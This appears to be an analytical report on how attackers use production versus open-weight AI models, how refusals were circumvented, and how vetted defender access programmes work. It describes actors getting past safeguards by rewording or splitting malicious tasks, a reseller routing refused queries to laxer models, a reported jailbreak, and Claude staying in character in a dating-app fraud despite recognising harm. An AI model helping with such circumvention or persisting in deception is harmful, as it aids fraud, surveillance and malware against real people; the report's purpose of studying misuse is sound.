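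Even people who chose a Chinese model sometimes got answers from Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. One of these customers, probably someone connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. Moonshot also kept some of the answers to train its own models, so it had a reason to use Claude besides the quality of its answers.

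Commercial models also come with a ready-made agent. GTG-20006 could direct much of its operation by editing the instructions it had written for Claude Code. An attacker who runs a stripped model needs separate software that lets the model use tools. This advantage is probably shrinking, because anyone can now download attack frameworks that provide most of that software. Several groups in the September report used these frameworks.

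Cost is another reason for attackers to use production models. Many security teams can't afford to run a top open model in-house, so a small criminal group is unlikely to be able to either, whereas commercial access can be free. An Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations, and other attackers used stolen keys, so someone else paid. In Mali, one subscriber used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards.

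The best explanation for attackers' use of production models may be that much of the work in a malicious operation looks like ordinary work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious requests for cyberattacks. The hackers OpenAI caught had mostly asked for things that would be harmless in another setting, and the company found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities.

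Fraud depends even less on requests that a model would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements, analyse the accounts, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Some workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

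A Chinese app studio had Claude play the customers' matches on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for any role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the customer was paying in the belief that the match was human. Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning in a few conversations, for example when a customer was seriously ill, but it stayed in character. A helpful-only model would have added very little to this fraud, because Claude refused almost nothing.

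### How refusals changed the operations

In other cases Claude did refuse, and the actor changed the request. A Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to produce daily content for a radio station in the Central African Republic that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up and funded. Claude turned pro-Russian talking points into news scripts and wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the actor attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, and the actor kept the criteria but gave them neutral names.

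The refusal may have protected the people who would have been named, in a country where such an accusation can get someone arrested or killed. But it did little to hinder the propaganda operation, which continued to broadcast until Anthropic removed the account.

The September report gives a refusal rate only for the Iranian malware developer with the free accounts. Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were malicious on their face. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks, and the developer was able to build Windows spyware that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and extracted passwords from the browser. A refusal rate measured on blunt requests is therefore a poor measure of what a patient user can obtain. Anthropic saw the developer build and test these tools but did not see them used on victims.

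The same report contains several other operations in which the safeguards stopped part of the work:

| Operation | What the safeguards stopped | What the actor still got |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a fabricated dossier that Claude recognised as political defamation | Help with milder wording; tools to run about 1,000 fake accounts |
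| Recruitment of informants among Uyghurs in Syria, from China | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiles of people to approach, messages in Syrian Arabic, live translation of replies |
| Monitoring of dissent by Chinese local security bodies | A weekly report on the suppression of unrest | After a new prompt, guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under "control" |
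| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many surveillance tools, including a browser extension that collected users' identities |
| Guided weapons project in northern Yemen | Many requests, but not all | Guidance software for a rocket that the group test-fired |

The safeguards tended to stop requests that mentioned the harmful purpose, but often allowed the software, translation and analysis work that served it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the rewording took or how much worse the results were, so it is unclear how much the safeguards hindered these actors. They may have considerably hindered the group in Yemen, which hid what its software was for and split the work over many sessions. The group's rocket test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic doesn't connect the failure to the refusals.

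OpenAI had a similar experience with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found its videos on YouTube with no more than four views each, and its most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

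This case only partly supports the view that attackers use production models. According to the user's reports, teams in the province had tried Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. ChatGPT was useful for editing paperwork, but the campaign's posts don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI concludes that malicious users may use different models at different stages of their work.

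OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published four months later, describes the opposite choice. Two groups, probably based in China, used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI says it can't tell why. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When one group asked for the design of a system to monitor people's opinions online, ChatGPT gave general advice about storing the data but none about collecting it. Neither this report nor the February one covers hacking, so OpenAI's 2025 findings remain the closest comparison with Anthropic's cyber cases.

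### When filters push users to another model

In the biology cases, the filters did more than make people reword their requests. Anthropic describes five scientists or groups whose research could help develop medicines or weapons. It doesn't name them or claim that any of them meant harm, so these are cases of risky research rather than known attacks.

One researcher spent weeks planning work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block that subject. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given.

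One platform resold AI model access to dozens of life scientists. When a customer's question was likely to be refused, the platform sent it to a competitor's model with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The filters had little effect in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the proposed experiments aimed to weaken the virus. The other two cases involved toxins. Anthropic says the filter worked as designed in both, since its purpose is to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. It doesn't cover new compounds that might become either drugs or poisons.

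The distillation case shows users moving between commercial models for the same reason. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled so much of the result. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, and Anthropic saw them give weaker safeguards as the reason. Zhipu looked for a permissive model, as Talos expects attackers to, but it chose among hosted production models because it wanted abilities that its own open models lacked.

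### How much a ban takes away

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to these operations, but many actors had prepared for that or recovered quickly. The platform for life scientists was back within days. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news used 29 Claude accounts. Companies can make bans harder to evade by warning each other. For example, Anthropic found a propaganda campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a returning offender.

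These cases show that an attacker can get serious help without a helpful-only model, but they don't rule out that such a model would help more. Anthropic infers how much Claude helped from the conversations, and nobody has compared the same groups' results without AI or with an unrestricted model of equal ability. GTG-20006 might have moved faster with an unrestricted model, and the group in Yemen probably would have, given how many of its requests the safeguards blocked.

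How much a ban hurts also depends on whether the operation still needs the model. A French advertising company that needed new articles every day used Claude to write at least 8,913 of them for about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic cut it off before the sites had found much of an audience. The surveillance platform in Mali runs on local models on the agency's premises, so the ban stopped only further development. The Yemeni group had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works offline. Losing Claude would interrupt GTG-20006 each time a security product began detecting its malware. Any exploit that GTG-10007 had already finished would still work until the manufacturer found and fixed the flaw.

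## The view that developers and vetted defenders have the least restricted models

The people known to have the strongest models with few refusals work for AI developers or for security organisations the developers have approved. The developers' testers have helpful-only versions, and the approved teams have production models that refuse much less of their work. On this view, some defenders are closer to having helpful-only models than criminals are, who either use hosted models with safeguards or run less capable open models.

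This view is about strong models. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed refuses less than any model a developer sells to vetted customers, so a criminal who runs one is literally less restricted than those customers. Vetted teams have the advantage of a stronger model that will do most of what they ask. The size of that advantage depends on the terms of the vetted access programmes, which OpenAI and Anthropic both reorganised during 2026.

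### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would offer qualifying defenders tiered access to its models' stronger cyber abilities. In May 2026 it illustrated how the tiers differ with a request to write and document an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. OpenAI said a user with default access to GPT-5.5 would get either a warning with a link to the access programme or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.

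The programme now runs under the name Daybreak and has two levels. Blue covers everyday defence, such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red covers authorised security assessments, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and vulnerability research. The current terms from OpenAI set out which models refuse less at each level:

| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
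|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
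| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations apply by describing their security work and capabilities, and OpenAI decides case by case. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

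An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faces the same safeguards on GPT-6 Astra as a member of the public. This matters a great deal for some work, because Astra with standard access completes hardly any requests for a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for people with Blue.

Approved users still face some safeguards at both levels. Filters can still block, slow or reroute a request, and the model can still decline one. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. AlgeriaTech News, a secondhand source, reported that the programme had thousands of verified defenders as of May 2026.

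### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with two separate programmes. Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The other programme, the original Cyber Verification Program, loosened the safeguards on the regular Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

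In October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Glasswing members will move into the least restricted tier. That suggests about 200 organisations there, while Anthropic's terms give no total for the other tiers. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

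| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit and attack-tool development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
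| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it follows certain rules for securing accounts. Red Team applicants must also run background checks and limit the work to devices they control. They must show that they test systems for a living or have a serious in-house team, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

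Some requests are off limits in every tier, including any that state a malicious purpose and any for help with extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) or the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a vetted security team is subject to the same biology filters as everyone else. Anthropic warns members that the model may still refuse work their tier allows.

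### Mythos and Fable as two forms of one model

In early June, Anthropic wrote that it had kept Mythos Preview from the public because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strict filters, and Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Anthropic has kept this arrangement for each version since.

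In the latest pair, Fable 5.2's filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocked cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology questions go to Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean it mostly removed mistaken blocks. This helps programmers whose harmless code looked suspicious, but not penetration testers whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose.

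Customers' access differs in model strength as well as in filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models try to rediscover known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, a regular model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, so vetted access to the newest Opus may be more useful for this work than access to the previous Mythos.

Large customers can also get some of the benefit of Mythos without joining the programme. Claude Security, a product for Enterprise plan customers, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan their code, watch for new flaws as the code changes and track repairs. This may be enough for a company that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own software.

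### How close vetted access comes to helpful-only

Models offered to vetted users still refuse some requests, so they aren't helpful-only. Irregular proposes having experts rate each request on five scales, including how much harm it could do and how much it would help a defender, and then setting a threshold for which requests to allow. A very strict policy would allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Vetted access in effect moves that threshold for people whose identity and work the developer has checked, so they can get help with riskier requests than the public can.

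For approved work, a vetted user's model may differ little in practice from a helpful-only model. The model answers almost every step, and the user has no reason to disguise requests in ways that would make the answers worse. If a vetted team gets 99 steps in 100 answered, it will complete a ten-step task about 90% as often as it would with a helpful-only model. Astra's 92% on proof-of-concept exploits with vetted access shows that refusals need not reduce performance much even on that kind of work.

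Outside the approved work, vetting does not narrow the gap between Claude and a helpful-only model. It is legal and sensible for a company to rehearse a denial-of-service attack on its own network, but Anthropic would not allow Claude to help even in the Specialized tier. A helpful-only model would help with that, and also with an influence campaign or a poison, which no security team's approval covers.

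The strict description therefore fits developers' own testers much better than it fits their customers. The testers can run helpful-only versions of models not yet on sale, as well as research models that will never be sold. Few people have this access, and they mostly use it to measure risks, so a hospital or a software maker benefits only indirectly.

### Who is left out

Vetted access does little for defenders who can't get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber abilities, in a field where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. A company can do damage by refusing an applicant even if it isn't malicious or careless, for example because its forms suit large organisations better than small ones.

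Both companies let volunteers and independent researchers apply, but only for the lower level. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team access as an individual. A small testing firm can, but it needs a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for reporting a flaw, or both at least a year of business registration and two testers with certificates in offensive security. Neither company offers its programme to individuals on free plans, and OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region.

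Many small organisations rely on an outside security company, which adds another hurdle. OpenAI bars members from using Daybreak for customers and refers them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic allows customer work if the security company gets separate approval for each service. Only the security company's staff may direct the model, and the customer receives their finished work.

Defenders outside the United States also have to worry that US export controls will cut off their access. In June 2026 the US government imposed such controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone demonstrated a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 because of a weakness unrelated to their own conduct. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocks the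 technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's notice about restoring Mythos 5 mentions only "a set of US organizations".

The companies can answer part of this objection. The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a free service for volunteers that scans open-source projects with its strongest models. It also started a programme that sends models and engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that the company announced in August.

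These offers mostly help people find and repair flaws in their own software. They are less useful to a small charity that discovers an intruder on its network and needs a model to analyze the malware that night.

### Emergencies and stolen accounts

The Hugging Face intrusion lasted a weekend, about as long as Anthropic's two-day target for its fastest decisions on access. A Red Team application takes at least two weeks. After approval, an administrator must still assign access to particular staff on most business products, and customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos. Rejected applicants must wait a week before reapplying.

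Defenders could avoid waiting for approval during an attack by applying in advance. An approved team can start at once, and a team that applies for a higher tier gets the lower one in the meantime if it qualifies. But many small organisations will discover that they need access only during a break-in. Users who already have access can also face delays. Someone with individual access from OpenAI who has lost every way of signing in must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key.

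Criminals also have a reason to steal vetted accounts, since one would give them a strong model with few refusals and no need for a jailbreak. At least one criminal has already tried to reach a Claude model before its release. The companies have responded with unusually strict account rules. At least every seven days, Defense members must replace the keys that let their software call Claude, so a stolen key soon expires. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from them and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. The cap on users in the higher tiers also limits how many accounts a thief could target in any one organisation.

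Anthropic also guards against misuse by monitoring members, who generally have to let it keep their data. People may review conversations that automated checks have flagged. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the deal as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Some researchers will refuse it, since firms such as Crowdfense already keep their most sensitive work off hosted models. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans a system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

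Requirements such as managed devices and background checks make the accounts harder to steal, but also harder to get. A bank can meet them easily, while a two-person testing firm may find them expensive. The programmes can't fully solve both problems at once, and for now they prioritise security in the higher tiers.

Defenders without vetted access, or who don't want a developer watching their work, can run an open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Vetted teams can keep one as a fallback for requests that Mythos still refuses. But organisations that can't afford the machines or the staff often also struggle to get approval.

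### What vetted defenders have found and fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. The figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher.

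A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and the record on fixing flaws is much worse than the record on finding them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's initiative had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed only 97, or about 6%. Some delay was to be expected so early, because maintainers need time to check a report and write a fix. But the problem lasted into October, when Anthropic wrote that the many discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Security experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also called repair the real bottleneck.

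Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the best evidence of a benefit that reached users. Its April release included 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Mozilla has its own security engineers and controls its own releases, so it could act on the findings much faster than a volunteer maintainer. In November, its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

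Vetted defenders have done a lot of work with these models, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from lifting restrictions. Mythos Preview was stronger as well as less restricted, and Mozilla had already fixed flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 in March. A fair test would give the same team Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards, and count the flaws it fixed with each.

### Three groups of defenders

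Defenders' access to less restricted models varies so much that refusals hold some of them back and hardly affect others.

Vetted defenders have the strongest models on sale and get few refusals in the work their approval covers. A Red Team member writing exploits is still limited mainly by the banned activities, occasional mistaken blocks and the developer's monitoring. Someone with OpenAI's Blue level faces more restrictions, because the newest models still handle that person's requests like anyone else's.

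Self-hosting defenders run open-weight models on hardware they control. No developer can filter their requests or cut them off during an emergency, but their models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones.

Ordinary customers use production models with the standard safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that these safeguards block most cyber work on its general models, though customers can still review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. The students in the Scale AI refusal study used models with standard safeguards, as do the many organisations that have never applied for other access. The complaint about refusals applies most to these customers, especially when they need to understand an exploit quickly.

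An organisation can change groups or belong to more than one. Hugging Face passed through all three during and after its July intrusion.

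## Whether developers' reports show which models attackers choose

AI developers catch only some of the misuse on their own services and publish the cases they find most notable. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine doesn't appear in these reports, even if they break into many companies. This selection bias distorts what the reports seem to show about which models attackers choose.

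The attackers in a developer's reports are probably not typical even of its own malicious customers, because someone who spreads a job over several accounts is harder to detect than someone who does everything in one long conversation.

Accounts also don't correspond reliably to people. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and rotate through them to get around usage limits, so a single attacker may be behind dozens of bans. Other attackers use someone else's account. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have looked like the victim's own until someone noticed.

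### The same 832 bans in three invented worlds

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts can't show that most attackers use production models. Suppose there is only one developer, no attacker has more than one account or uses more than one model, and the attackers who don't use the developer's product all run private models. None of the attackers running private models would then be among the banned accounts.

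| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using the production model | 1,040 | 8,320 | 8,320 |
| Share of them the developer catches | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Accounts in the developer's study | 832 | 832 | 832 |
| Attackers using private models | 260 | 8,320 | 74,880 |
| **Share of all attackers using the production model** | **80%** | **50%** | **10%** |

The developer could publish the same study in all three worlds. To calculate the bottom row, it would need to know how many malicious users it misses and how many attackers never use its service, but its records contain neither number.

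Changes in the number of bans over time are just as hard to interpret. Bans would rise if more attackers used the service or if the developer got better at finding them. They would fall if safeguards deterred attackers from using the service, even if those attackers continued with open models.

### What security vendors have to gain

Much of the evidence from outside the AI companies comes from security vendors. Customers who believe that attackers work without restrictions have more reason to buy security products, so vendors may give such attackers more attention than the facts justify. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the company's chief executive writes that stopping breaches in the age of AI agents "requires a single platform", which is what CrowdStrike sells. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*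 (2026) presents findings on autonomous attacks alongside a Google product for defending against them.

CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had mostly used Claude. Four months earlier, Antipov (2026) had published an article headlined *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse").

CrowdStrike's finding suggests that vendors' sales motive doesn't clearly push them toward either account of which models attackers use. A criminal who talks Claude out of its refusals is about as frightening as one who runs an open model that doesn't refuse. The sales motive is a better reason to doubt vendors' claims about how dangerous attackers are than their claims about which models attackers use.

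### Malware that names its model

Some malware sends requests to an AI model while it runs on the victim's device. Anyone who takes the program apart can see which model it contacts, without help from the model's developer.

The best-described example is PROMPTSPY, a program that gives an intruder control of an Android phone. The security company ESET found it first, and Google Threat Intelligence Group later examined it in more detail. PROMPTSPY converts the contents of the phone's screen into structured text and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The model replies with an action and a screen position, and the malware simulates a tap or swipe there. One use is to pin the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it keeps running. An app for blind users might send a model much the same request, so it is not surprising that a production model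 would answer.

Two more families call Gemini. PROMPTFLUX does so experimentally, to rewrite its own code, and HONESTCUE requests disguised code that security products are less likely to recognise. A fourth, PROMPTSTEAL, calls an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba through Hugging Face's hosting service. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, said PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation.

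Google published most of this research, and it can recognise misuse of its own service more easily than misuse of anyone else's, so three out of four is not a measure of Gemini's popularity among criminals. The method also favours hosted models. A phone can't run a large model, so the malware has to reach one over the internet, and a well-known commercial service is the simplest choice. The attacker could set up a private server instead, but would have to keep it running and hide it from investigators.

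The model that a piece of malware calls may also differ from the one that helped to write it. Someone could build PROMPTSPY using a model with its safeguards removed, run on their own computer, and still have the malware call Gemini from the victim's phone.

Attackers who choose open-weight models don't always run them privately. Those behind PROMPTSTEAL chose a model that anyone can download but used it on another company's machines, where the host could in principle have noticed the requests and cut them off. They gave up some of the freedom that makes open models attractive to attackers, presumably because using a hosted model was easier.

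### What investigators find at the victim's end

Incident responders start from an attack and work backwards, so they can find attackers whom no AI developer has noticed. Responders can often tell that an attacker used a model, but rarely which one.

In May, Google reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. A group of criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers, provided the attacker already had a valid password. The script contained many textbook-style explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but it does not believe the model was Gemini, so the attackers could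 have used any other commercial model or an open one.

The same problem arises with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers have used against Ukrainian organisations. Both hide their harmful code among large amounts of harmless filler. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL has comments marking certain blocks of code as unused, which suggests that someone asked a model for filler and pasted in the answer. Many models would write comments like these, and nothing in the code shows whether the model normally refuses harmful requests.

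Investigators can sometimes identify an attacker's framework, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its progress, but this doesn't tell them which model the attacker used. Google analysed a suspected Chinese group that used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with help from Google's incident-response arm, Mandiant, advises organisations on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks.

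SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) quotes Google's finding that TeamPCP, a group of credential thieves, planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours with "an AI coding chatbot". The quotation doesn't name the chatbot.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, has made one of the few statements about attackers' choice of models to come from an organisation with nothing to sell. In November 2026 it described incidents in which automated attackers probed many organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers now work fast and cheaply because they combine frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller usually passes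 its customers' requests on to a commercial model. The agency's explanation therefore covers both attackers who avoid the big developers' products and those who use them through a middleman, without indicating which are more common.

### Records that attackers left exposed

Attackers sometimes leave their own records where researchers can read them. These records can show which model the attackers used, even if its developer noticed nothing.

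Cisco Talos's collection of exposed chat logs, in which closed models predominate, is biased toward those models. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) explains that the logs are files that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the machines where people run them. People use these tools mainly with hosted models, so a search for such files will find mostly closed models whatever attackers prefer. The collection also leaves out attackers who were careful enough to expose nothing.

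Even a long log may not connect a model to a crime. One Turkish-speaking operator took over internet-connected file-sharing programs and used them to mine cryptocurrency on up to 582 machines at once. The operator used AI to run and repair servers, but the conversations that Talos recovered don't show whether the operator also used it to build the mining software. A French-speaking credential thief left no conversations, only standing instructions for an AI assistant and the resulting tools and stolen data.

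CrowdStrike had a better view of which models its four groups used, because all four had left the servers behind their attacks open to the web. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups used mostly versions of Claude, along with some open-weight DeepSeek models, in attacks between May and August. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Because CrowdStrike could see the use of open models as well as closed ones, its finding that the groups mostly used Claude is stronger evidence than Talos's logs.

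Four groups is still a very small sample. If only half of all hacking groups used Claude, four groups picked at random would all be Claude users one time in sixteen. CrowdStrike also didn't pick at random, since it could study only groups that had left their servers open. Such groups may be equally careless about using a service that can identify and ban them. Because many companies host DeepSeek's models, finding one in use doesn't prove that the group ran it privately.

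*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups broke into numerous organisations with fairly simple software. CrowdStrike took this to mean that the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the budget for tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. If so, both cheap open models and stolen accounts on expensive closed ones should become more attractive as attackers expand.

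### Forums and markets

Criminal forums are another source of evidence, one that AI developers don't control. Members recommend models, complain about bans and sell each other accounts, and researchers can count how often they mention each product. But these counts measure what people discuss, which may differ from what they use. Beginners ask more questions than experts do, and someone with a private model that works well has little reason to advertise it. Posts about jailbreaks may be common because jailbreaks keep failing and people need new ones.

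Sellers may also mislead buyers about which model they are getting. Google's February threat tracker found that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, depended on jailbroken commercial products. A researcher who counted its customers as users of a private criminal model would have misclassified them.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the September edition of Google's tracker, which found that criminals' demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had risen sharply. Average prices on underground markets, which are harder to fake than posts, had more than doubled during 2026. In a small example of the same demand, Talos's logs show a Chinese-speaking operator using an AI assistant to try to get more use out of hosted models than their quota allowed.

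Rising prices for access to hosted models are good evidence that many criminals want to use those models. They don't show how many criminals prefer open models, because anyone can download an open model for free, and those downloads aren't reflected in any price.

### Operations that use more than one model

OpenAI's investigations had already suggested that some attackers switch models between stages of their work, so counting each attacker under one model may be misleading. Mitchell reports that Google saw a group linked to China use several models while writing exploit scripts, drafting phishing messages and fixing errors.

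The surveillance platform in Mali could reasonably count as misuse of Claude or of local models. Anthropic treats it as misuse of Claude, which did the engineering, but an investigator who examined the finished system would find the local models that let it keep running after the ban.

One operator in Talos's logs switched to an uncensored model partway through. The operator, a Spanish speaker, had built an AI agent to look for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The first model resisted, and the operator spent a long time trying to persuade it. The uncensored model then did the work quickly. The agent later broke into real apps and copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

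This case would have looked like a success to the first model's developer, whose records would show a malicious request, a refusal and a user who eventually gave up. The harm came later, through another model whose use the developer couldn't see. A developer may therefore report a high refusal rate even though many of the refused attacks went ahead on other models.

Attackers can also obtain hosted models and the hardware to run private ones in a single break-in. In one case Google described in September, an intruder got into a company's cloud account through an exposed access token. The intruder switched on AI services, rented computing power and applied for more graphics processors, all at the victim's expense. High costs discourage small groups from running large open models, but much less so when a victim pays.

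### What attackers do after a ban

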